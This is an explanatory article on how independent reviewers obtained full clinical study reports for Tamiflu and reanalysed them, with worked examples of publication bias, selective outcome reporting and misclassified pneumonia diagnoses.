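# Tamiflu, reboxetine and other cases in which outsiders obtained regulatory dossiers and overturned conclusions

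## What a drug dossier contains and who gets to read it

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first persuade a regulator that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); in the European Union the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does most of the scientific assessment. The company usually runs or pays for the trials itself, and it sends the regulator a dossier, the full set of documents in its licence application. Doctors, patients and health ministries mostly learn about the same trials from journal articles of a few pages. In several cases outsiders (people or bodies other than the product's maker and the regulator that licensed it) have obtained parts of the fuller record and compared them with the articles. The best documented cases concern the influenza drug oseltamivir (brand name Tamiflu) and the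 antidepressant reboxetine. In both, the outsiders judged the drug less favourably than earlier readers of the published literature had. The drug cases are also of interest outside medicine, because developers of AI systems likewise test their own products and publish summaries of the results.

How much an outsider can learn about a drug trial depends on which documents they have. A trial is recorded in a series of documents, from notes made at the patient's bedside to the journal article, and at each stage someone makes choices that later readers may be unable to see. A small invented trial illustrates the process.

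### An invented trial

A company hopes that its pill for acute bronchitis will spare people a course of antibiotics. It enrols 200 patients, and a computer randomly assigns 100 to the pill and 100 to a placebo, a tablet that looks the same but has no active ingredient. Because of this randomisation, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so a large difference at the end points to the pill. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which tablet. Researchers call this blinding, and it keeps people's hopes for the drug from affecting what they report and record.

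Before the first patient enrols, the company writes a protocol. It specifies one primary outcome, which the company will use to judge the trial: whether the patient needs an antibiotic within 28 days. It also lists ten secondary outcomes, such as whether the patient is still coughing on day 7, but these do not decide whether the trial succeeded.

At the end, 18 of the 100 patients on the pill have needed an antibiotic, against 20 of the 100 on placebo. The risk ratio is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group:

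(18/100) ÷ (20/100) = 0.90

A value of 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio compares odds instead of risks, that is, patients with the event against patients without it:

(18/82) ÷ (20/80) = 0.88

The two ratios are close when the event is uncommon, but the gap widens as it becomes more common. If 60 and 80 patients had needed antibiotics, the risk ratio would be 0.75 and the odds ratio 0.375, so a reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio can greatly overestimate a drug's benefit. The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the difference in risk. In the original example, the difference is 2 percentage points, or 0.02, so doctors would have to treat 50 people to keep one from needing an antibiotic.

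To interpret that figure, we need to know how much of it could be due to chance. Statisticians usually use the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. For a risk ratio, they calculate the interval using the natural logarithm. The logarithm of 0.90 is −0.105, and its standard error is √(1/18 − 1/100 + 1/20 − 1/100), or 0.29. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives an interval from 0.51 to 1.60. The interval includes 1, so the trial has a null result. The data are compatible with a pill that nearly halves the need for antibiotics and with one that raises it by 60%, so the trial has not proved the pill useless.

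### From the patient's form to the pooled analysis

Trial staff record what happens to each patient on a case report form. If a patient tells a nurse on day 9 that she felt dizzy and fell in the kitchen, the nurse writes it there. No later document is as detailed. A blank form is also useful because it shows which questions the staff asked and which they left out.

The company's data staff then turn the forms into individual participant data, the patient-by-patient records behind every summary figure. This takes judgement. Someone has to file the nurse's sentence under a standard term, and if they choose "dizziness", the coded data won't record the fall. *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* (Zarin and Tse, 2016) gives the example of a trial that measures the change in a tumour's size after three months. The researchers must choose a type of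 scan, a method for calculating volume from the images, a rule for unreadable images and a policy on patients who dropped out. The protocol settles some of these choices in advance, while others probably rest on ad hoc expert judgement. An outsider with only the final coded data can check the arithmetic but cannot recode the events. Around 2009, outsiders ordinarily saw neither the forms nor the data.

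Next the company writes the clinical study report, its full report of one trial. The layout follows a guideline, ICH E3, that regulators and industry associations from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed in 1995. The American text, FDA's *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1996), asks for these parts:

- a synopsis, usually of no more than three pages, with numerical results
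- the ethics approvals, the investigators, the objectives and the plan of the trial, including randomisation, blinding, doses, outcomes and any changes to the plan
- an account of the patients, with dropouts and departures from the protocol
- an efficacy evaluation and a safety evaluation, with written narratives of deaths and other serious adverse events
- a discussion, followed by tables and figures
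- appendices with the protocol and its amendments, a blank case report form, the randomisation codes, the statistical methods, listings of data by patient, and completed case report forms for deaths, other serious adverse events and withdrawals due to adverse events

The Roche reports on oseltamivir averaged about 1,300 pages, with a median of about 900. According to *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*, a 2013 survey of 78 reports on 14 products found a median of about 450 pages of text and main tables, plus some 550 pages of patient listings. The sample was not random, because nobody has a list of all existing reports. The median protocol was 62 pages long. The median synopsis was 5 pages, about the length of a journal article, and the article's readers never see the rest of the report.

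Even a regulator may not have the whole report. The guideline requires the company to prepare the appendices but lets an authority choose to receive them only on request. The FDA wanted them in the submission unless its reviewers agreed otherwise. Outsiders had access to even less. The researchers who surveyed the 78 reports could read completed case report forms for only one trial, and for only a fifth of its participants.

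In 2009 clinical study reports were in practice confidential. Companies had submitted trial data after being assured that regulators would protect trade secrets, and the FDA held that the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 did not cover data on safety and effectiveness, as Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) recount in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*. European practice was no more open. In 2007 Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses treatments for the statutory health insurance system, asked the EMA for the reports on an inhaled insulin, and the agency replied that it needed the manufacturer's consent. The institute also routinely asked companies directly, but Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues (2012) report in *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* that it succeeded for less than 40% of the studies it assessed.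 The EMA announced a more open policy in November 2010.

The regulator's staff read the dossier and write their own review, which at the FDA includes separate medical and statistical reviews. It leaves out most of the patient-level detail. Its great advantage over the journals is that it also covers trials that later fail, because the FDA hears of the trials a company plans to use in its application before they begin, according to *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*, which adds that the efficacy part of a review usually runs to tens of pages. By 2009 anyone could download many of these reviews from the FDA's website. For older drugs a researcher had to file a request, and *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* relied on such a request for risperidone, which was approved in 1993. The site concentrated on approved drugs and approved uses, and the FDA blacked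 out some passages as proprietary. Few people looked at the reviews, and the specialists in evidence reviews interviewed for *Strategies for obtaining unpublished drug trial data* were generally unaware of what regulators held.

The remaining documents are public and short. The company drafts the product label, which typically describes the trials in a few paragraphs, and the regulator approves the wording. The company also fills in the trial's entry in a public registry, giving the design and primary outcome at the start and, in some cases, summary results at the end. In 2009 the results section of the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, was about a year old. A registry entry can report details that the journal article omits. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared the registry entries and articles for 202 trials that had results in both. Only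 2 registry entries gave the number of people screened for eligibility, against 131 articles, but the registry more often gave the number of patients lost to follow-up.

The investigators write the journal article, often with company employees. It condenses the methods into a page or two and omits the protocol, the analysis plan and the listings. The last document is the meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of several trials. Academics write many of these and companies write some. A typical meta-analysis reduces each trial to one line of figures per outcome, and if it is based on journal articles, it contains only the trials and outcomes published in them.

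### How a null result becomes a favourable one

Suppose the company runs the bronchitis trial four times with the same design. The trial described above is trial A.

| Trial | Antibiotics, pill group | Antibiotics, placebo group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.60) |
| B | 12 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 0.50 (0.26 to 0.94) |
| C | 23 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 1.28 (0.74 to 2.22) |
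| D | 25 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 1.56 (0.89 to 2.74) |
| All four | 78 of 400 | 78 of 400 | 1.00 (0.75 to 1.33) |

Because the groups are all the same size, adding up the patients is a fair way to pool the trials, and the pooled result shows no effect. Suppose the company submits only trial B to a journal. Every number in the article is correct, but a doctor who reads it will conclude that the pill halves the need for antibiotics, with a number needed to treat of about 8. Even a careful meta-analysis of the published literature will reach the same answer, because trial B is the only published trial. This is an example of publication bias, the tendency for trials with favourable results to be published more often than others. Journals are only partly to blame. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) cites a follow-up of American studies in which journals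 had rejected only 6 of 124 unpublished ones. In most cases the investigators had never submitted a manuscript.

Selective reporting can occur with trial A alone. The company publishes the trial but leaves out or changes some of its outcomes or analyses. One of the ten secondary outcomes is cough on day 7, which 30 patients on the pill and 45 on placebo still had. That gives a risk ratio of 0.67, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.96, and an article built around this result would make the trial look successful. But even if the pill does nothing, each outcome has about a 2.5% chance of favouring it with an interval that excludes no effect. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A reader who knew there were ten outcomes could allow for this, but the article mentions only one.

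The company can also keep the primary outcome and change which patients it counts. The figures of 18 and 20 come from the intention-to-treat population, which is everyone randomised, analysed in their assigned group. Suppose that 12 patients stopped taking the pill early and 9 of them later needed antibiotics, while 4 stopped the placebo and 1 of them needed antibiotics. An analysis of only those who finished their tablets compares 9 of 88 patients on the pill with 19 of 96 on the placebo, and the risk ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.52. The interval still includes 1, but the pill looks much better because the analysis leaves out people for whom it may have failed.

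Detecting each of these distortions requires a different record. A registry that lists all four trials would show that three have no published results. The protocol for trial A would show that cough on day 7 was never the primary outcome, and the study report would show whom the analysts had excluded. A reader would need the case report forms, or something close to them, to discover that a coder had filed a fall under "dizziness". Even complete access to the data from trial B would not reveal trials A, C and D. Zarin and Tse conclude that patient-level data are most useful in addition to a complete registry with summary results.

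### Four meanings of "overturned"

When outsiders obtain a fuller record and disagree with the accepted view of a drug, people often say they have "overturned" it, a word that covers four different findings.

Including all the trials may reverse the estimated effect or eliminate it. Someone who knew only trial B would estimate the pill's risk ratio at 0.50, but the estimate from all four trials is 1.00.

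A claim can lack support without having been shown to be false. Suppose the company advertises the pill as protection against pneumonia, and the four study reports contain 3 cases among 400 patients on the pill and 6 among 400 on placebo. The risk ratio is 0.50, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 1.99. An outsider can fairly object that the trials do not establish the claim, but cannot conclude from them that the pill does not prevent pneumonia.

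The dossier may reveal new harms. The published article described the pill as well tolerated, but the case report forms show that 28 of 400 patients on the pill fell, against 8 of 400 on placebo. The risks are 7% and 2%, so one more person falls for every 20 treated, a figure known as the number needed to harm. Such a finding can change a doctor's decision even if the estimate of benefit stays the same.

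Finally, the record may show that the company never properly tested a claim. A health ministry might have bought the pill believing that it stops bronchitis from spreading within a household. If the blank case report form has no question about anyone else in the home, re-analysing these trials can't show whether it does, and someone would have to run a new trial.

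## How the Tamiflu study reports were obtained, 1999 to 2013

Tamiflu, made by the Swiss company Roche, blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme that the influenza virus needs to leave an infected cell and spread to others. Regulators have broadly agreed that the drug shortens influenza by about a day if patients start it early. The long dispute was over whether it also prevents complications, especially pneumonia, and the hospital admissions and deaths that can follow. Governments stockpiled Tamiflu partly to prevent these outcomes, at a time when outsiders could not read the reports of most of its trials.

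### Approval and the Kaiser analysis

The FDA approved Tamiflu for the treatment of influenza on 27 October 1999, according to *Roche Announces New Data on Recently Approved Tamiflu* (1999), a press release from Gilead, Roche's American partner. The agency accepted that the drug shortened the illness. *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, puts the reduction at 1 to 1.5 days for patients who take the drug within 48 hours of falling ill. The FDA did not accept that Tamiflu prevented complications, and Doshi and colleagues report that it required a statement to that effect on the label. On 20 November 2000, the agency announced that it had also approved Tamiflu for preventing influenza in people aged 13 and over (FDA, 2000). This second approval covered protection of the person taking the drug, and the agency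 never approved Tamiflu for stopping that person from infecting others.

The FDA objected to Roche's advertising of Tamiflu in a letter dated 14 April 2000, the only letter about the drug listed in the agency's *Warning Letters and Untitled Letters to Pharmaceutical Companies 2000*. According to *Roche Tamiflu Ad Letter Continues FDA Scrutiny Of New Flu Drugs*, an article in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, the agency objected that the claim that Tamiflu "reduces the duration of the flu" overstated what the drug could do. Doshi and colleagues, who cite the same letter, write that the FDA also found that Roche had broken the law by claiming an effect on complications.

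It is hard to show that a drug reduces complications of ordinary seasonal influenza, because they are rare. If 1 patient in 100 goes to hospital, a trial with 300 people in each group would have about three admissions per group, and chance could easily double or halve either number. Researchers usually address this by pooling several trials. Roche did so before licensing and sent the unpublished analysis, with reports on the individual trials, to the FDA and the EMA. According to the National Audit Office, the two agencies disagreed about it. The FDA judged that the result was not statistically significant. The EMA included it in its assessment, and the European Commission authorised the drug in June 2002.

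In 2003 Kaiser and five co-authors published another Roche-sponsored pooled analysis in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*. They combined ten randomised trials that the company had run in the late 1990s and concluded that Tamiflu reduced complications, antibiotic use and hospital admissions, both in healthy adults and in those at higher risk. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in journals. For the other eight, doctors reading the article did not have the protocols or full results, and could not check how trial staff had diagnosed complications.

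Official bodies nevertheless relied on the Kaiser article. Advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, said that Tamiflu would lower the chance of complications, and the US Department of Health and Human Services said that it would cut hospital admissions and save lives. Doshi and colleagues trace most, and perhaps all, of these claims to that article. The EMA is at least a partial exception, because it had Roche's earlier analysis before Kaiser's appeared.

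### The stockpiles

In the early 2000s avian influenza was spreading from birds to people, and governments feared a pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) advised them in 2004 that antiviral drugs could reduce complications, hospital admissions and potentially deaths. Its plan for suppressing a new pandemic at the source also assumed that mass use of Tamiflu would interrupt transmission, although the FDA had not approved the drug for that purpose. By the time swine flu appeared in 2009, the United States had bought nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu, according to a newspaper cited by Doshi and colleagues.

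According to audited figures, the UK Department of Health bought nearly 40 million units of Tamiflu between 2006-07 and 2012-13 for £424 million, at 2011-12 prices. It spent another £136 million on Relenza (zanamivir), a similar drug from GlaxoSmithKline, in case the virus became resistant to Tamiflu. From 2009-10 to 2012-13 patients used 2.4 million units of Tamiflu, and the department wrote off 10 million. Some stock expires in any stockpile, but 6.5 million of the units written off, worth £74 million, were wasted because the health service had kept poor records of how it stored them during the 2009 pandemic.

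The department made its first purchase without a business case because it thought the matter urgent. In 2007 the Cabinet Office reviewed the evidence and found no published study showing fewer deaths, and very limited evidence on complications and hospital admissions. The government's scientific advisers still recommended that the modellers assume a 40 to 50% reduction in both admissions and deaths, which they had inferred partly from unpublished evidence. On that assumption, the 2008 business case put the net benefit of all the pandemic measures at about £32 billion a year in the worst case, and recommended expanding the antiviral stockpile to cover 80% of the population, up from 25%. The department later settled on 50%.

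The purchase may still have been sensible. A severe pandemic could do so much damage that even a weak drug would be worth its price, and the National Audit Office thought a stockpile was likely to be justified even on more cautious estimates of Tamiflu's effect. But the model's estimate was not cautious, and outsiders could not check the trials behind it.

### A comment from a paediatrician

The Cochrane Collaboration publishes systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the trials of a treatment. Its 2006 review of neuraminidase inhibitors had found that they reduced complications. In July 2009 the swine flu pandemic was under way, and the British and Australian governments had commissioned an update. Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, then sent Cochrane a comment on the existing version. He objected that the reviewers had based their conclusion on Kaiser's article and "not on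 your own data analysis" (quoted in Cohen 2009, *Complications*). Hayashi suspected that the eight unpublished trials had mainly determined Kaiser's result.

The objection was serious because people trusted Cochrane reviews as independent checks on a drug, and on this point the reviewers had only repeated a company-sponsored figure. Anyone who cited both Kaiser and Cochrane was therefore citing the same evidence twice.

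Doshi (2009) recounts in *Neuraminidase inhibitors* that the review team began trying to obtain the data in August 2009, first by asking the authors. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Reports probe Tamiflu benefits, call for clinical data transparency* that Frederick Hayden, one of Kaiser's co-authors, could no longer find the raw data after several moves and suggested that the team ask Roche. Hayden said that the 2003 findings were still valid, and he supported the reviewers' request for access. Other authors did not have the data.

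Tom Jefferson, who led the review, wrote to Roche in September. On 8 October the company declined, because another independent group was starting a similar meta-analysis and the two might conflict. It also proposed an agreement that would have required the reviewers to keep all the data, and the agreement's existence, confidential. They refused to sign. A systematic review has to show readers where its figures come from, which the agreement would have prevented.

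### A promise and 3,200 pages

On 8 December 2009 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published the updated review. The team had dropped the Kaiser analysis because they could not verify eight of its ten trials. Without it they had no evidence that Tamiflu reduced complications, though nobody had shown the claim to be false. After its own investigation, the journal also reported that medical writers had drafted papers on the drug for the academics named as authors. At least one of those academics denied it.

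In the same issue, Roche pledged to put "full study reports" for the ten trials on a password-protected site "within the coming days". The reviewers received about 3,200 pages. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2011) explain in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, the published plan for their next review, that they had received only one of the four or five modules that make up a complete report for each trial. This came to about 320 pages a trial, roughly a quarter of the average full report. The protocols and the full history of amendments were missing, so the reviewers could not compare what the company had planned to measure with what it reported. They did not notice the gap immediately, and Roche later pointed out that they had seemed satisfied in March 2010.

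Even the first modules contradicted the journals. The two most cited articles on Tamiflu each described a treatment trial. One did not mention serious adverse events, and the other stated that no drug-related ones had occurred. The modules listed ten serious adverse events in nine participants across the two trials, and the trial investigators or the company had classified three as possibly related to Tamiflu. Ten events are too few to show that the drug is dangerous, but a reader of the two articles would have had a wrong idea of what happened in the trials. The reviewers also calculated that data for 2,691 of the 4,813 people in placebo-controlled trials (56%) had never been published.

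Jefferson and colleagues therefore decided to stop using journal articles and take their data only from clinical study reports, for which they needed far more than ten first modules. They would list every trial of the drug under the manufacturer's protocol number, because a report and the article based on it could name different authors. They posted the plan for five months of public comment.

### Roche's reasons

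Doshi and colleagues published a dated list of the reasons Roche gave them between October 2009 and January 2012, with their replies. They were one side of the quarrel, but the list quotes the company's letters directly. The reasons fall into several groups:

- **Confidentiality.** In August 2010 Roche wrote that it had disclosed as much as patient confidentiality, data exclusivity and intellectual property allowed, and more than third parties usually receive without a confidentiality agreement.
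- **The reviewers themselves.** In the same letter Roche doubted their independence. It accused one of them of making incorrect statements to an official inquiry, and complained that they copied journalists into their emails.
- **Need.** In January 2011 it told them that they already had all the trial data they required. Many of the other trials they had asked for were studies of how healthy volunteers absorb the drug, and so of little use in a meta-analysis. The rest were published or summarised on its website.
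- **The role of regulators.** In April 2011 it wrote that assessing detailed information on benefits and risks was the job of the regulatory authorities.

Some of Roche's objections were reasonable. Study reports do contain information about patients, and when Roche asked for the team's analysis plan, the reviewers agreed that the request was fair and sent their protocol in December 2010. But patient privacy does not explain why Roche withheld trial protocols, which contain no patient data, and the company could have removed identifying details from the other documents. The reviewers also argued that only they could decide what their review required. They asked Roche to be specific about its concerns over their independence and say they never got a direct answer.

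In *Roche responds* (Cohen 2012), the company states that it had made full clinical study data available to health authorities around the world. This appeal to regulators was also weak because making data available does not necessarily mean sending them, and the reviewers had by then learned from the EMA that the agency did not have everything.

### The European files

The reviewers had turned to the EMA because it had just changed how it handled requests for trial documents. Gøtzsche (2011), in *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, describes how he and a colleague at the Nordic Cochrane Centre asked the agency for the protocols and study reports of two anti-obesity drugs. The agency refused, citing commercial interests and the administrative burden, among other grounds. They complained to the European Ombudsman, who inspected the files, found no commercially confidential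 information in them, and publicly accused the agency of maladministration. The EMA agreed to release the documents in 2010, three years after the request.

In 2011 the Tamiflu team made its own freedom of information request and received further sections of the study reports, tens of thousands of pages in all. These were also incomplete. The EMA told the team in letters of May and July 2011 that it lacked full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never expressly asked Roche for them.

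The National Audit Office reported instead that the EMA had study reports for all completed trials, but without the patient-level data. The two accounts may be compatible, because companies applying for a European licence could withhold the patient-level parts of each report until the agency requested them, at 48 hours' notice. An official could therefore truthfully say that the agency had a report on every trial, even if the reviewers were right that many of the reports were not full ones.

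In January 2012 Cochrane published a review based on the records the team had. Only 15 of more than 100 possible Tamiflu trials met its conditions, which included an available study report and no unresolved questions about the trial's methods. The reviewers found that the drug shortened symptoms by about 21 hours and increased nausea, vomiting and headache. They found no evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. They reached no conclusion about complications or transmission because the records were too incomplete.

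### What each body had seen

By then, at least five organisations had made statements about Tamiflu and complications based on quite different records. The table follows the National Audit Office's comparison, with additions from Doshi and colleagues and from Jefferson and colleagues.

| Body | Evidence it had | Position on complications |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Dossier, study reports and patient-level data for all completed trials | Not shown to be reduced |
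| EMA | Dossier and study reports without patient-level data; at least 15 reports not full | Some evidence of fewer complications needing antibiotics |
| CDC's advisers | Probably the published Kaiser article | Reduced |
| WHO (2004) | Published literature and an expert consultation | Could be reduced, along with admissions and potentially deaths |
| Cochrane (2006) | Published literature and some unpublished company data | Reduced |
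| Cochrane (2009) | Published literature, without Kaiser | No evidence of a reduction |
| Cochrane (2012) | Incomplete study reports and regulators' documents | Impossible to judge |

Of the official bodies discussed here, the FDA had the fullest access to the trial data and made the weakest claim about Tamiflu's benefits. It could rerun the company's analyses from the patient-level data, and its staff had followed the drug through development. WHO and the CDC's advisers, who relied on published work, were much more confident. The FDA stated its caution publicly on the drug's label, but according to Doshi and colleagues, it never challenged the more ambitious claims made by the CDC and by its own parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services.

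Access does not fully explain why the agencies reached different conclusions. Roche sent its first pooled analysis to both the FDA and the EMA, and the FDA rejected it while the EMA cited it. Gøtzsche notes that the EMA's product information described the reduction in complications as highly significant (P = 0.001). The agencies seem to have applied different standards to the same evidence, and the EMA later told the British auditors that the evidence on complications was "not particularly extensive". England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost, had less access than either regulator but was still cautious. It found the data limited, with the most consistent evidence for reduced antibiotic use and no clear evidence on pneumonia or hospital admissions.

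### The release of the full reports

On 29 October 2012 the *BMJ*'s editor publicly appealed to John Bell, a member of Roche's board, to have the data released (Godlee 2012, *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data*). In the same week the journal opened a website with the emails and letters exchanged since September 2009, so that readers could judge the company's answers for themselves (Payne 2012, *Tamiflu*). Roche rejected the letter's account of its transparency. It told BioCentury that it had supplied 3,200 pages and that the researchers had declined to sign a confidentiality agreement when they asked for more (*Roche infectious news*). It also maintained that investigators could consult more detailed reports of all the Kaiser trials on its password-protected site, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ renews pressure on Roche to release all Tamiflu trial data*.

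Roche's argument that regulators already did this work was further weakened that month, when the EMA began infringement proceedings against the company. British inspectors had found that Roche had not fully reported a significant amount of safety data on 46 medicines, including Tamiflu. The regulators saw no immediate safety concern and took no action on any of the products. But they had not had the data until the inspection, and the National Audit Office reports that they were still assessing it in 2013.

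GlaxoSmithKline was the first to hand over complete reports, for Relenza, in early 2013. In April Roche told Cochrane that it would release its own over the following months, after editing them to protect patients and legitimate commercial interests. The offer covered all 74 Roche-sponsored trials, according to FDAnews. *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (Torjesen, 2014, *BMJ*) reports that Roche had complied by September 2013. The reviewers had first asked for the reports four years earlier. In their April 2014 review, they again found no good evidence that Tamiflu reduced serious complications. A chronology by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) records that 107 full study reports became public the day the review was published.

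## What the full Tamiflu reports showed

In April 2014 the reviewers published their analysis of the full reports in two papers. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues' Cochrane review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in adults and children* (2014), covered both Tamiflu and Relenza. A shorter *BMJ* paper, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), covered Tamiflu alone. Both confirmed that Tamiflu shortens influenza a little, and that people who take it before they fall ill are less likely to develop symptoms. The pooled figure for pneumonia, the complication that had worried governments most, also favoured the drug, but it became much harder to interpret once the reviewers had read blank copies of the forms on which trial staff recorded the diagnosis.

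### From 83 trials to 20

The team had obtained reports on 83 Tamiflu trials from Roche and the EMA. They wanted randomised trials that compared the drug with a placebo in people exposed to naturally occurring influenza, which excluded studies of how healthy volunteers absorb the drug. A first screen left 23 trials, and the team included 20 of these, with 9,623 participants, in the formal analysis. Roche had sponsored all 20.

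Reviewers who work from journal articles seldom need such a screen, because an article has few parts to compare. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza* (Heneghan, Onakpoya and colleagues, 2016), a longer report by the same team for Britain's National Institute for Health Research, describes the procedure. Two reviewers reconstructed each trial from its report, using a template based on CONSORT, a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. The whole team then met to decide whether to use the trial. Its report had to be complete, internally consistent, and consistent with other documents about the same trial. The team also indexed where documents from the FDA and NICE mentioned each trial.

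The reviewers discovered some wrongly attributed adverse events only when they compared the summary tables with the listings of individual patients.

As planned, the reviewers took no trial data from journal articles. By their new count, 60% of the patient data from Roche's large placebo-controlled treatment trials (3,145 of 5,267 people) had never been published. The unpublished trials included the biggest one, M76001, which had enrolled just over 1,400 people.

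The documents for the two drugs came to more than 160,000 pages, so few other groups are likely to repeat the review from the beginning. But they can check parts of it through the James Lind Library, an online archive on the history of treatment testing, which links to the study reports the team used and to comments by the review's editors and referees.

### Who counted as having influenza

Doctors cannot reliably tell influenza from other winter infections by examining the patient, so the trials enrolled people with influenza-like symptoms and used laboratory tests to establish who had the virus. One test checked for live virus in a sample taken at the start. Another measured antibodies in the blood at the start and again some weeks later, and a fourfold rise counted as evidence of infection. Roche's analyses concentrated on the participants these tests had identified as having influenza,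 known as the infected subpopulation.

Roche had an obvious reason for this choice, since a drug that acts only on the influenza virus can't help someone with a different infection. But the second blood sample is taken after treatment, so if the drug affects the test result, the two groups left in the analysis are no longer comparable.

Jefferson and colleagues found signs of this. Adults who took Tamiflu were less likely than those on placebo to show the fourfold rise in antibodies, with a risk ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.97), a difference of about 5 percentage points. In children the ratio was 0.90 (0.80 to 1.00). The drug may weaken the antibody response, although its manufacturers maintained that it did not affect antibody production.

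An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 700 people in each group have influenza and 14 in each group get pneumonia, so the drug does nothing to prevent it. All 700 on placebo show the antibody rise, but only 650 on the drug do. If 5 of the 14 treated patients with pneumonia are among the 50 whose antibodies didn't rise, the analysis compares 9 of 650 with 14 of 700. The risk ratio is 0.69, and a useless drug appears to prevent nearly a third of pneumonias. If none of the 14 is among the 50, the ratio is 1.08 and the drug looks slightly harmful. The direction of the error depends on which patients are excluded, which an outsider usually can't know.

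The reviewers avoided the problem by analysing the intention-to-treat population, which includes everyone randomised. This also matches ordinary practice, because doctors often prescribe Tamiflu before they have a test result. But if a third of the participants do not have influenza and the drug works only in those who do, the average effect across all participants will be smaller than the effect in the infected.

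### Symptoms and hospital admissions

In adults, Tamiflu shortened the time to first relief of symptoms by 16.8 hours (8.4 to 25.1), from 7 days to 6.3. The benefit was larger in otherwise healthy children, at 29 hours (12 to 47), but the reviewers found no effect in children with asthma. A rival analysis gave a similar average for adults, 17.8 hours, and 25.2 hours among infected adults alone, according to the NHS's *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*. So the full reports did not overturn the basic claim that Tamiflu shortens symptoms. The size of the benefit is a little uncertain because many participants had missing data, and regulators had noted missing diary cards, on which patients recorded their symptoms.

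For hospital admission in adults, the risk ratio was 0.92 (0.57 to 1.50). The difference was 0.15 percentage points, which implies that about 18 in every 1,000 people on placebo went to hospital, compared with about 17 in every 1,000 on Tamiflu. The interval is compatible with anything from a 43% reduction to a 50% increase. The British modellers described above had assumed that the drug would cut admissions by 40 to 50%. Only the low end of that range falls within the interval, so the trials cannot rule out a 40% reduction, but they give planners little reason to expect one. The trials also concerned ordinary influenza, mostly in people who were not seriously ill, and the effect on admissions might be different in a pandemic.

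The result was similarly inconclusive for complications that trial staff classed as serious or that caused the patient to leave the trial. The estimated risk was 0.07 percentage points lower on Tamiflu, with an interval from 0.44 points lower to 0.78 points higher.

### What the trials recorded as pneumonia

Pneumonia seemed at first to be the exception. In the adult treatment trials the risk ratio was 0.55, so the drug appeared to prevent nearly half of all cases. The risk difference was 1.00 percentage point (0.22 to 1.49). Together these two figures give the risk on placebo:

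1.00% ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 2.2%

The risk on Tamiflu was thus about 1.2%, and doctors would have to treat 100 adults (confidence interval 67 to 451) to prevent one case. These limits correspond to risk ratios of about 0.33 and 0.90, so the result is statistically significant. Someone with only these numbers would probably conclude that Kaiser had been right about complications.

But none of the trials defined pneumonia. Doctors normally confirm the diagnosis with a chest X-ray, and no Tamiflu treatment trial reported an effect on X-ray-confirmed pneumonia. No study report gave laboratory or other diagnostic confirmation. In 14 of the 20 trials, staff prompted participants to report any secondary illness to the investigator, who wrote it down. The review's term for this outcome is "self reported, investigator-mediated, unverified pneumonia". Some of these patients surely had pneumonia, but others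 may have had bronchitis or a bad cough.

The blank case report forms, several of which Heneghan and colleagues reproduce, showed that the trials had gathered these diagnoses in different ways. The form for trial M76001 put adverse events and intercurrent illnesses (new illnesses during the trial) under one heading. Trial WV15670 used a form headed "Secondary illness", and trial WV15978 used a two-page form headed "Diagnosis of secondary illness". The reviewers therefore compared trials whose forms asked for specific diagnostic details with trials whose forms did not, pooling treatment and prevention trials of both Tamiflu and Relenza.

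| Type of case report form | Risk ratio for pneumonia, both drugs |
|---|---|
| Non-specific | 0.50 |
| Specific | 0.93 |

Tamiflu's apparent protection against pneumonia was almost entirely confined to the trials with the vaguer forms. In the five treatment trials that used a more detailed form, its effect on pneumonia was not statistically significant. If the type of form made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two ratios would arise by chance in about 1 comparison in 40 (P = 0.025).

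Random mistakes in diagnosis usually make two groups appear more alike, so vague forms should have hidden a benefit rather than created one. The forms could have exaggerated the benefit only if mistakes were more common among patients on placebo. In the treatment trials this could have happened because both drugs relieve symptoms. A patient who still has a heavy cough on day 6 is more likely than one who has recovered to complain to the investigator, who may write "pneumonia" on a form that requires no evidence. A drug could therefore reduce reports of pneumonia by making people feel better sooner, whether or not it prevents infection of the lungs.

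The evidence for this account is indirect. It comes from comparing different trials, and nobody randomised which form each trial used, so those with detailed forms may have differed in other ways, such as the drug they tested or the health of their participants. Pneumonia was also rare, and splitting so few cases makes each estimate less precise. The trials with detailed forms may have been too small to detect a real effect. Jefferson and colleagues therefore concluded that the trials "do not settle the question" of whether Tamiflu reduces complications. They found no significant effect on bronchitis, sinusitis or middle-ear infection in adults or children, or on pneumonia in children.

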